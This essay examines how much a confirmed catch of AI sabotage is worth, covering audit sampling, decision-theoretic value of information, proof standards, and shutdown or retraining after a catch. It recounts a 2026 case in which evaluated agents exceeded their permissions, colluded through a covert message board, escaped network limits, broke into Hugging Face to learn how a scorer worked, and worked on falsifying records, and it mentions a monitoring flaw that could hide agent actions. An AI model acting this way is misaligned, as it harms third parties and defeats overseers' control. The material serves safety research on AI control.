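# What a confirmed AI sabotage attempt is worth, and how much auditing it justifies

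## What counts as a confirmed catch, and how one is established

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as writing and running code, searching files, sending requests to other machines and passing work to other agents. A large developer may run tens of thousands of them at once, and its staff can read only a small part of what they do. The developer therefore relies on audits, in which a person, often with help from software, checks a sample of an AI's actions. The audit budget is the money or staff time available for these checks in a given period. Each audit uses some of that budget, so someone has to decide how large the sample will be.

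Audits turn up bugs, wasted effort and misunderstood requests. They may also turn up sabotage attempts, in which an AI deliberately tries to harm or subvert the people it works for. Safety researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI pursues misaligned aims (aims at odds with those its developers intended) while hiding them.

The chance that a sample includes a sabotage attempt depends on how often the AI tries. In their January 2024 Redwood Research essay *Catching AIs red-handed*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris give an example in which an AI makes 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over its period of use, and the developer carefully checks the first 0.25% of that use. The chance that at least one attempt falls in the checked part is 1 − 0.9975^1000, or about 92%. For an AI that makes only ten attempts, the same formula gives about 2.5%. Auditors can also fail to recognise an attempt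 that is in the sample. The detection rate is the chance that they recognise a real attempt when they audit it.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris were writing mainly about "escape", their shorthand for acts that are hard to reverse, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers. They count a model as caught when the developer finds inputs on which the model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if the model were not looking for opportunities to take them. One strange action is therefore not enough. The developer must be able to demonstrate the behaviour, and it must occur too often to be plausibly accidental. In their example, one copy of a model plants a security flaw in the company's code, a second reviews the code without writing the tests that would expose the flaw, and a third uses the flaw to try to take control of a machine.

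The model should also be the one the developer uses or is about to use. Catching a similar model, trained in the same way, would be enough to justify a shutdown or persuade outsiders, but it would help less with preventing the next attempt. Other kinds of evidence raise the probability of scheming without counting as a catch. Redwood Research lists models that researchers have deliberately trained to show features of scheming, indirect signs from a model's psychology or internal workings, and bizarre inputs that provoke bad behaviour but would hardly ever occur in use.

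A case counts only if the developer is "extremely confident" in it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris give practical reasons for this high bar. A policy of shutting down after every catch would be too expensive if many catches were mistaken. Outsiders would have no reason to trust the evidence, and experiments built on a mistaken case would mislead researchers. They expect proof to come from a series of increasingly large investigations, the last perhaps conducted with the company's models switched off. They think doubtful cases are still worth studying, but much less valuable.

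The definition fits sudden, dramatic acts better than slow ones. An AI could also do damage by making its research work slightly worse over months, without any single piece of work looking deliberately bad. Greenblatt and Shlegeris set this kind of sabotage aside, but say a developer could probably still establish intent from the actions taken together. That would be hard, because slightly sabotaged work looks much like ordinary poor work.

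### Why a catch has value

A safeguard may block a sabotage attempt automatically without anyone looking at it. The company then avoids the harm but learns nothing, so the attempt has been stopped but not caught. A catch adds knowledge, which decision theory has a standard way to value. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) defines the value of information as the difference between the expected result of deciding with it and the expected result of deciding without it. Even striking evidence has no value by this measure if it would not change any later decision.

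Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming. If it keeps using the model, it gains 100 if the model is sound and loses 500 if the model is scheming. If it withdraws the model, it gains and loses nothing. Without further evidence, the company should keep using the model, because the expected result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Suppose it then adds an audit programme that never accuses a sound model and has a 50% chance of catching a scheming one before the loss occurs. If the company withdraws the model after a catch, the expected result rises to 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 65, so the programme is worth 25 before its own cost. No audit could be worth more than 50, because a company that knew for certain whether its model was scheming would have an expected result of 90.

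A company that would carry on even after a catch expects 40 with or without the programme, so the programme is worth nothing to it as information. The programme may still prevent some damage directly. If the intercepted action alone would have done 20 in damage, the programme saves 0.05 × 20, or 1. The value of a catch is the harm it stops directly plus whatever the response adds. In this example the response adds the larger part, which depends on the response probability, the chance that those in charge act on a confirmed catch in the way that gives it its value.

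### Four steps of proof

Proving that an AI is scheming takes four successive findings: a flag, a confirmed unauthorised act, confirmed intent and confirmed scheming. Each one after the flag requires additional evidence.

A flag marks an action as suspicious before anyone has investigated it, and it doesn't rule out any innocent explanation. Unusual network traffic or an odd line in an agent's written reasoning can raise a flag.

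To confirm an unauthorised act, investigators need a record of what happened, the agent's instructions and permissions, and proof that the agent was responsible rather than an employee or an outside attacker. They have to rule out misconfiguration, because agents sometimes have access that nobody meant to give them, or receive tasks that a missing file makes impossible. They also have to rule out ambiguous instructions. An agent told only to make a set of tests pass has not plainly broken a rule if it edits the tests.

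Intent requires more evidence, because an agent may break a clear rule by mistake. Investigators have to show that the agent knew the act was forbidden and that its aim was harmful. They can often establish the first from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. For the second, they can use the comparison of rates in Redwood Research's definition. If a careless but honest programmer would leave a certain security flaw in one program out of 1,000, and the model leaves it in 30 out of 100 repetitions of the same task, carelessness is a very poor explanation.

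Score-seeking is harder to exclude. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn to break rules to get a better score, which researchers call reward hacking. Such an act can be deliberate, forbidden and damaging even if the model doesn't aim to harm the developer. Investigators can test for score-seeking by changing the incentive. If the act stops when nobody scores the task, or when the honest route becomes easy, the model was probably seeking the score. If it continues, sabotage becomes the better explanation. A flagged action becomes a confirmed catch only when investigators have shown that it was deliberate and intended to harm, so an act that stops when the incentive changes does not qualify.

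To establish scheming, investigators would need signs that the model has an aim that persists across tasks and that it hides this aim from people. One deliberate bad act is not enough, since it may have another cause, as Redwood Research concedes, such as reward-seeking that has spread from training into new situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises what a full investigation would have to settle, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The questions include whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, whether different copies colluded, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the behaviour goes back to particular training runs. METR says such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

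A catch can be valuable without this last proof. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also consider the other plausible causes of deliberate bad acts "pretty concerning", and a company may have good reason to withdraw a model whatever caused its behavior.

### How many flags are real

Most flags will be false if sabotage is rare, even when the audits are good. Suppose one action in 10,000 is sabotage, and auditors flag 50% of sabotage attempts and 0.1% of innocent actions. In 20,000 audited actions, they would flag one of the two sabotage attempts and about 20 of the 19,998 innocent actions, so about one flag in 21, or 5%, would be real.

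The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the following figures for 2 million audited actions show.

| Assumptions | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 2,000 | 1 in 21 |
| Detection rate of 100% | 200 | 2,000 | 1 in 11 |
| False flags on 0.01% of innocent actions | 100 | 200 | 1 in 3 |
| Sabotage in one action per million | 1 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,001 |

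Detecting every sabotage attempt roughly doubles the share of flags that are real, while cutting false flags tenfold multiplies that share by seven. Neither helps much if sabotage is a hundred times rarer than the company assumed, and before its first catch, a company has little basis for estimating how rare sabotage is.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows how much more evidence investigators need after a flag. The odds that a random action is sabotage are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 500 times as likely for a sabotage attempt as for an innocent action (50% against 0.1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 20. To be 99% sure, investigators need odds of 99 to 1, so the further evidence must be about 2,000 times as likely if the sabotage is real as if it is not. Two independent findings, each 45 times as likely if the sabotage is real as if it is not, would be enough. A second reader's agreement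 about the same transcript does not count as an independent finding, because whatever misled the first reader may also mislead the second.

Escalating only some flags to a full investigation saves time. If a full investigation takes eight hours, investigating all 21 flags for each real attempt found takes 168 hours. Suppose a ten-minute reading clears nine in ten of the false flags and none of the real ones. The first readings take three and a half hours and leave three flags to investigate fully, which brings the total to 27.5 hours. The saving depends on the quick reading clearing no real attempts, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

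A company needs to be surer that a flag is real before an expensive response than before an inexpensive one. If a response costs C and would prevent a loss of L from a real attempt, it is worth taking once the probability of a real attempt exceeds C/L. Pausing one test run might cost a hundredth of the loss at stake, so a flag with a one-in-21 chance of being real is enough to justify it. Withdrawing a product from every customer might cost half the loss at stake, so the chance would have to exceed one in two. Redwood Research's demand for extreme confidence makes sense for expensive responses, but applying it to a pause would make the company wait for proof it does not need.

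### The Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to a public test of these distinctions came between May and July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes several occasions when people saw part of the problem before anyone understood it.

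In May, during training, agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. On 12 May one of them used it to ask for a missing file. Others found the notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the store. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, which their restrictions were supposed to prevent. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI observed both the message board and the internet access.

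On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic then grew until the store failed late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that a message board existed or why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board, and between 11 and 13 July they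 broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through a combination of security alerts, which its software sorted using a language model, but did not know where the attack came from. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events to attribute the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, and said the model behind it was still unknown. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

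Another alert at OpenAI on 19 July concerned unusual activity in its own systems. At first, nothing connected it to the news from Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response and had found the same outside account in its investigation. OpenAI stopped the evaluations that day and disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

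By Howard's measure, the signals of May and 27 June were worth nothing, because the agents went on running as before. The June signal is more instructive because the responders had most of the facts. Two weeks before the attack, they knew which test the activity came from and how the agents were communicating, but they lacked a reason to treat it as more than the hacking expected from a hacking test. The alert of 5 July had some value because it led to repairs, but these dealt with a weakness in the software and did not change the decision to keep running the agents.

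The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Scanning is normal for an agent in a hacking test, and halting every run that included it might make the tests impossible. Still, stopping one run loses little, and by the C/L rule a modest probability of something serious would have justified it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also states that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alert also reached responders, so the new alert would have been enough only if the people who received it had read it differently.

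### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass their tests, but disagree about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes a familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the agents looked for solutions to their tasks to avoid solving them. Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. OpenAI's trials included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

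At OpenAI's offices, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained each answer in the permitted way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. An automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30.

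The two motives overlap, and METR warns that it often had trouble separating them in its analysis. On either account the agents wanted a passing mark, but METR's is more troubling because deceiving an examiner takes more planning than copying an answer. METR also found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to gather information for the others, and their reasoning referred to helping "peers" or the "collective". Simple score-seeking does not explain this, because an agent that gives up its own mark to help another is pursuing something broader than its own score, even if the other agent only gains a better mark.

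Of the four steps, the unauthorised act is established beyond reasonable doubt. The records of both companies match, and the instructions told agents to use only one specified flaw in one target. The agents' knowledge that the attack was outside their task is nearly as well established. METR found many agents that recognised this, and none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, that its task was impossible and that other agents were taking part, and decided to continue.

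Whether the case reaches confirmed intent depends on how broadly one reads "subvert". The agents tried to corrupt a test that OpenAI was using to measure a dangerous ability, and some worked on falsifying the record of their own actions. This matters because a developer needs to be able to trust such a test. But the reasoning that METR read was directed at the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, and OpenAI reports much the same. An AI working against its developer would have had more reason to hide from the staff than from a scoring program. On the evidence so far, the agents deliberately did something they knew was unauthorised in pursuit of a test score, which falls short of a confirmed catch of sabotage.

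Nobody has confirmed scheming either, and METR could not try to under its agreement with OpenAI. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Even this limited work took three researchers six days on site and about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lying in the model's analysis but could not rule it out.

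The investigation also focused on the attack on Hugging Face and the period from 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they had gained administrator control of a computing cluster by 19 July. The public account of what the agents were trying to do there comes from OpenAI, their developer.

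## Using a catch to stop or retrain the model

The most direct response to a confirmed catch is to stop using the model. In what Greenblatt and Shlegeris call the catch-then-shut-down plan, a company deploys a model that it thinks might be scheming, audits its work, and withdraws it after catching a sabotage attempt. Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, describes withdrawal in *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* as limiting access to a small group of people who know that they can't trust the model, which keeps it available for study.

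Under this plan, auditors need to catch one attempt before any succeeds, rather than stop every attempt for as long as the company uses the model. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore count a catch as a success when they judge a company's safeguards, just as they count a period of use without a catastrophe. This makes sense only if the company stops using the model or retrains it after the catch.

### Deploying a model that might be scheming

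Whether it is wrong to deploy such a model at all depends on how probable scheming is. Greenblatt and Shlegeris start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 25% and suppose that further evidence lowers it to 10%. They think that, at 10%, a company could reasonably pay to make sure it would catch a scheming model without also investing heavily in ways to keep using one safely after a catch.

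In the earlier example, the company gained 100 from a sound model and lost 500 from a scheming one, and its audits had a 50% chance of catching a scheming model before the loss occurred. Without audits, the company should refuse to deploy once the probability of scheming exceeds about 17%. If it audits the model and shuts it down after a catch, it can accept a probability of up to about 29%. At 25%, the company should expect to gain 12.5 by deploying with this plan, but to lose 50 if managers would ignore a catch.

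A promise to stop after a catch may also settle disagreement within a company, since both those who think scheming very unlikely and those who think it a serious danger may accept it. A catch would also have scientific and political uses, which add to the case for deploying the model under this plan.

A company loses least by stopping before customers depend on the model. In one of Greenblatt and Shlegeris's illustrations, the company catches a scheming model before deployment 30% of the time and during deployment 60% of the time. They are unsure whether catches before or during deployment are more likely in reality, but they suggest catches may come later because a model handles far more work once it is in use and may be able to tell real work from a test. If the illustration is roughly right, two out of three catches would come during deployment, when the company has more to lose by stopping.

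### Committing before the catch

Greenblatt and Shlegeris want companies to promise in advance to stop using a model that has tried to escape, though they concede that this sounds like an absurdly weak request. The company may need to act quickly, and many people with a stake in the model will oppose a shutdown. Customer contracts add to the pressure because they often penalise a supplier whose service is unavailable. A company could add a clause allowing it to disable a model without penalty, temporarily or permanently, if it finds evidence of an escape attempt.

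OpenAI adopted a limited commitment of this kind after the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had let a run continue because they saw no reason to stop it, which would not be sufficient grounds under the new rule. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The pause rule covers activity inside the company, and pausing that is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product.

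A company can also take back a promise it has made to itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change did not stop or restart any work, but it makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when the pressure to ignore a catch would be strongest. A clause in a customer contract is harder to drop because the customer has to agree.

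### How a catch changes the risk of continuing

As in the earlier comparison of cost with expected loss, a company that catches a sabotage attempt should stop when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of stopping. The catch shifts much of the uncertainty from whether the model is scheming to whether a later attempt would succeed.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris show how quickly that second danger grows. Suppose a company catches 99% of a scheming model's attempts and the other 1% succeed. If the model makes 100 attempts and the company learns nothing from its catches, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

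If each catch teaches the company enough to halve the next attempt's chance of success, that chance falls from 1% for the first attempt to 0.5% for the second and 0.25% for the third. The total risk never exceeds 2%, however many attempts the model makes. Half of that 2% comes from the first attempt, when the company has no example to learn from. This fits Greenblatt and Shlegeris's advice that safety researchers should concentrate on the period before the first catch.

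The total is low because the calculation assumes that each catch halves the risk. If each catch cut the risk by only 10%, the total over 100 attempts would be about 9.5%, and if each cut it by 1%, the total would be about 47%. The calculation also assumes that the company catches every failed attempt, although some may fail on their own or run into a safeguard without anyone noticing.

Their other example includes uncertainty about whether the model is scheming. Before any catch, a company puts that probability at 25%. It thinks a scheming model would have a 10% chance of escaping, so the overall risk is 25% × 10%, or 2.5%. It then catches an attempt, and the probability of scheming rises to 100%. But the investigation shows that several safeguards independently prevented the escape, and the company uses what it has learned to strengthen them. It now puts the chance of a future escape at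 2%, so the overall risk is 100% × 2%, or 2%. The company's estimate of the risk is a fifth lower than before the catch, even though it now knows that the model is scheming.

That result depends on the chance of escape falling fivefold, from 10% to 2%. Because the probability of scheming has risen fourfold, a fall of less than fourfold would leave the company in more danger than it had originally estimated. A company that started with a 10% probability of scheming would need a tenfold fall to get back to its original estimate of 1%, so a fall to 2% would leave it in twice the danger it had estimated.

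Part of the fall in risk happens automatically. Greenblatt and Shlegeris put the chance that a scheming model escapes before the first catch at 5%, half of the total. A catch rules that out, and the remaining chance is between 5% and 6% even if the company learns nothing. Getting from there to 2% depends on what the investigators find and whether the repairs work. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call their story optimistic. The investigators might find that the attempt nearly succeeded, which would give the company good reason to shut the model down. A scheming model might also make a clumsy attempt on purpose, so that the company overrates its safeguards.

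After a catch, the company may need to stop using the model even if the risk has fallen. Suppose an escape would do 3,000 units of harm and the model's work is worth 100 units, which the company would lose by stopping. At a risk of 2.5%, the expected harm is 75, so the company is right to use the model. After the catch, the risk is 2% and the expected harm is 60. If the work is still worth 100, the company should continue. But work from a model known to be scheming needs much more checking. If the extra checking halves the value of the work to 50, the company should stop, because that is less than the expected harm.

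### Why a company might carry on anyway

Shlegeris thinks companies might not stop. Some might carry on without a good reason, but he thinks even a responsible company could decide that a scheming model was worth the risk if using it would greatly reduce the danger from other AIs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit with a podcast, he made this argument about models that a company merely suspects of scheming. The company might have more careless competitors that don't plan to slow down, governments might have failed to coordinate, or other AIs might already have escaped. He said he would be surprised if companies could get their estimate of the chance of scheming below 5%. His essay extends the argument to models that a company has caught.

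He suggests that such a company keep most of its safeguards, become somewhat more cautious, and use every caught attempt to make the next one less likely to succeed. He suspects that this would add one to five times the risk the company had run before the first catch. He thinks that after 10 to 1,000 catches, the company would probably have enough data to remove most of the danger from escape attempts.

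The halving example is at the bottom of Shlegeris's range, because all the attempts after the first add about 1% between them, as much as the first attempt alone. At the top of the range, each catch would cut the risk by only about a sixth. The example in which risk falls from 2.5% to 2% is outside the range, because the 2% that remains after the catch is less than half of the 5% before it. Multiplying that 5% by one to five gives a remaining risk of 5% to 25%, two to ten times the overall risk the company accepted when it deployed the model.

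Some of the difference comes from what each calculation assumes the company does. Shlegeris's guess assumes it keeps using the model almost as aggressively as before, while the earlier example assumes it greatly strengthens its safeguards. Neither calculation uses data from real scheming models. A company that justified deployment with the earlier example should still consider that Shlegeris, who worked on that example, later made a much less reassuring guess.

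Shlegeris doesn't recommend carrying on except in desperate circumstances. He thinks a reasonable company that found a model in use was scheming would, at a minimum, tell the public and halt almost all use of that model and of every other model at least as capable. It would resume only if an independent group of AI safety experts, with no conflict of interest, believed that deployment was the company's best way to reduce risk. If a government had appointed such a group, the company would use it. Before deployment, the company would publish its decision, its reasons and the names of the group's members. All this would apply even if the company thought it had found the cause and fixed it in a new model. He guesses that companies would not be this responsible.

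There is also a moral objection to continuing to use a known schemer. Shlegeris later regretted that the first essay didn't call this morally dubious, since the scheming makes it more plausible that the AI is unhappy with its situation. In *Handling schemers* he adds that it is even more dubious if the AI has never consented to being used. The objection depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, continued use risks harming the model, in addition to any harm the model causes.

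### What retraining can achieve

A company that withdraws a model will usually want to repair it or train a replacement. Shlegeris imagines a company that looks for the cause of the scheming without any principled strategy, trains a new model with a fix, and deploys it. He suggests that a reasonable observer might still put the chance that the new model is scheming at about 60%. With the payoffs used above, a company should not deploy a model if that chance is above 29%, even with audits and a firm plan to shut down. So the company needs much better evidence for deploying the new model than its own belief that it has found the cause.

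*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) summarises a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, tried to train models not to scheme. As a stand-in for scheming, they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Different researchers built the tests separately, so that they would not resemble the training. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

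The effect was smaller on conversations meant to represent ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested. When the researchers removed that recognition from a model's written reasoning, covert actions became more common. The thirtyfold reduction may therefore overstate the benefit in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that rare but serious failures remained.

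Retraining also takes researchers' time, which may be scarce after a catch. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave much of the work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to try to repair a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five public tests before trying again.

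For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved the result on another test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

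Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

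A further trial was closer to what a company would need. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score in an automated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score covers only the same ten faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

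A company that has just caught a model attempting sabotage would face a harder problem, because there may be no public test for what the model did. Chen and colleagues found that fixes trained against a single test didn't carry over to other situations, so training against a single caught attempt probably wouldn't be enough either. They suggest building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of Anthropic's version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

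The company would also have to trust the agents doing the repair. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent intended them. A scheming agent could also sabotage the research, which is a good reason not to let a caught model, or one trained in the same way, help with the repair.

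OpenAI's work after the Hugging Face incident is the nearest real case of retraining in response to something like a catch. OpenAI expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. It also began building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions during long jobs. It then made a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the company's new flagship model in September 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

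That is a large improvement on a fault that had recently caused real damage. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the test resembles the incident that the training was meant to address. Visible misbehaviour can also fall because training has hidden a fault instead of removing it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 paper which found that production training increased reward-seeking while visible misbehaviour fell.

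### What companies stopped in 2026

The probability that a developer responds to a catch depends heavily on how much it would lose by responding. OpenAI paused training twice after incidents in 2026, for two weeks and for 11 days, and neither pause took a product away from customers. Neither incident was a confirmed catch of sabotage. OpenAI's readiness to pause on weaker evidence suggests that a short pause after a confirmed catch is fairly likely, provided the people in charge understand what they have caught. In June, the people in charge at OpenAI did not.

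The two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced it on 18 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) says it covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls this narrower than the word "pause" implies. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test the security of its research systems, and moved staff to security and safety work.

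OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. On 26 August, the company wrote that the run was waiting for smaller trials to test its safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Other research was resuming slowly under new controls, and some still needed further upgrades.

OpenAI said the new measures were partly a response to the attack and partly a response to the abilities of its coming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted they were part of a broader tightening of standards. If OpenAI would have paused for Astra anyway, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a catch. By its own account, though, the company did accept substantial engineering effort and significant delays to its research.

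OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the internal research model that had led the attack. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol in its products, even though Sol had also taken part and had copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. There was a reasonable argument for keeping Sol, since OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test. But OpenAI also had less to lose by quarantining the research model, which had no customers because OpenAI never intended to release it.

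The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, which OpenAI then fixed.

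*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access before restarting. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs by 22 October. Shlegeris's minimum policy concerns proven scheming, so OpenAI did not breach it by restarting. Had the policy applied, OpenAI would have needed an independent group's approval first. OpenAI's account gives its own tests and repairs as the grounds for restarting.

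Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. Here too, the company's products remained available.

Cancelling a release costs more. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra had shown this kind of fault 0% of the time in OpenAI's test a few weeks earlier, so the success with one model had not carried over dependably to the next.

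OpenAI did not resume that release. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results only on performance and price. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will give up a finished model over a safety fault, at least when customers can keep using the previous one and a replacement is weeks away. Acting on a confirmed catch in a model that customers already rely on would be more expensive, especially if every available replacement came from the same training.

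## Using a catch to study the failure and search for others

After a company stops a sabotage attempt, it still has the model and a record of what the model did. It can study both to find out why the attempt happened, and it can search older records for attempts that nobody noticed. This work may be worth more than preventing the immediate harm, because the company can apply what it learns to every later model.

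### What a real case adds to laboratory evidence

Researchers already train models to misbehave so that they can study them. For instance, they may train a model to hide an aim and then test whether their methods reveal it. Such a model reflects its makers' guess about what scheming looks like, so a method that works on it may fail on a real schemer that behaves differently. In the OpenAI research post *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

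Catching a model lets researchers study a failure that the company's ordinary training produced. They know which tools and instructions the model had, so they can repeat the task, change one condition at a time and see whether the attempt recurs. They can also measure how close the attempt came to succeeding. In a laboratory, that depends on how the researchers set up the test.

The Hugging Face case offered only part of this. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that customers had never used, though according to METR, OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was in OpenAI's products but ran without its usual safeguards in the test. Both models were pursuing a test score, so we can learn more from the case about reward hacking than about sabotage.

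The records do show how close the agents came to doing more damage. From 9 July, some of them worked on replacing a trusted software image (a packaged program that machines download and run) with their own. They put their version in OpenAI's internal package store. If OpenAI had then started or restarted a suitable test machine, it could have run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but does not credit a safeguard with preventing it.

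At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably ended their runs, and it doesn't know whether they would otherwise have achieved their goals. A company that judged its defences only by the outcome would overrate them.

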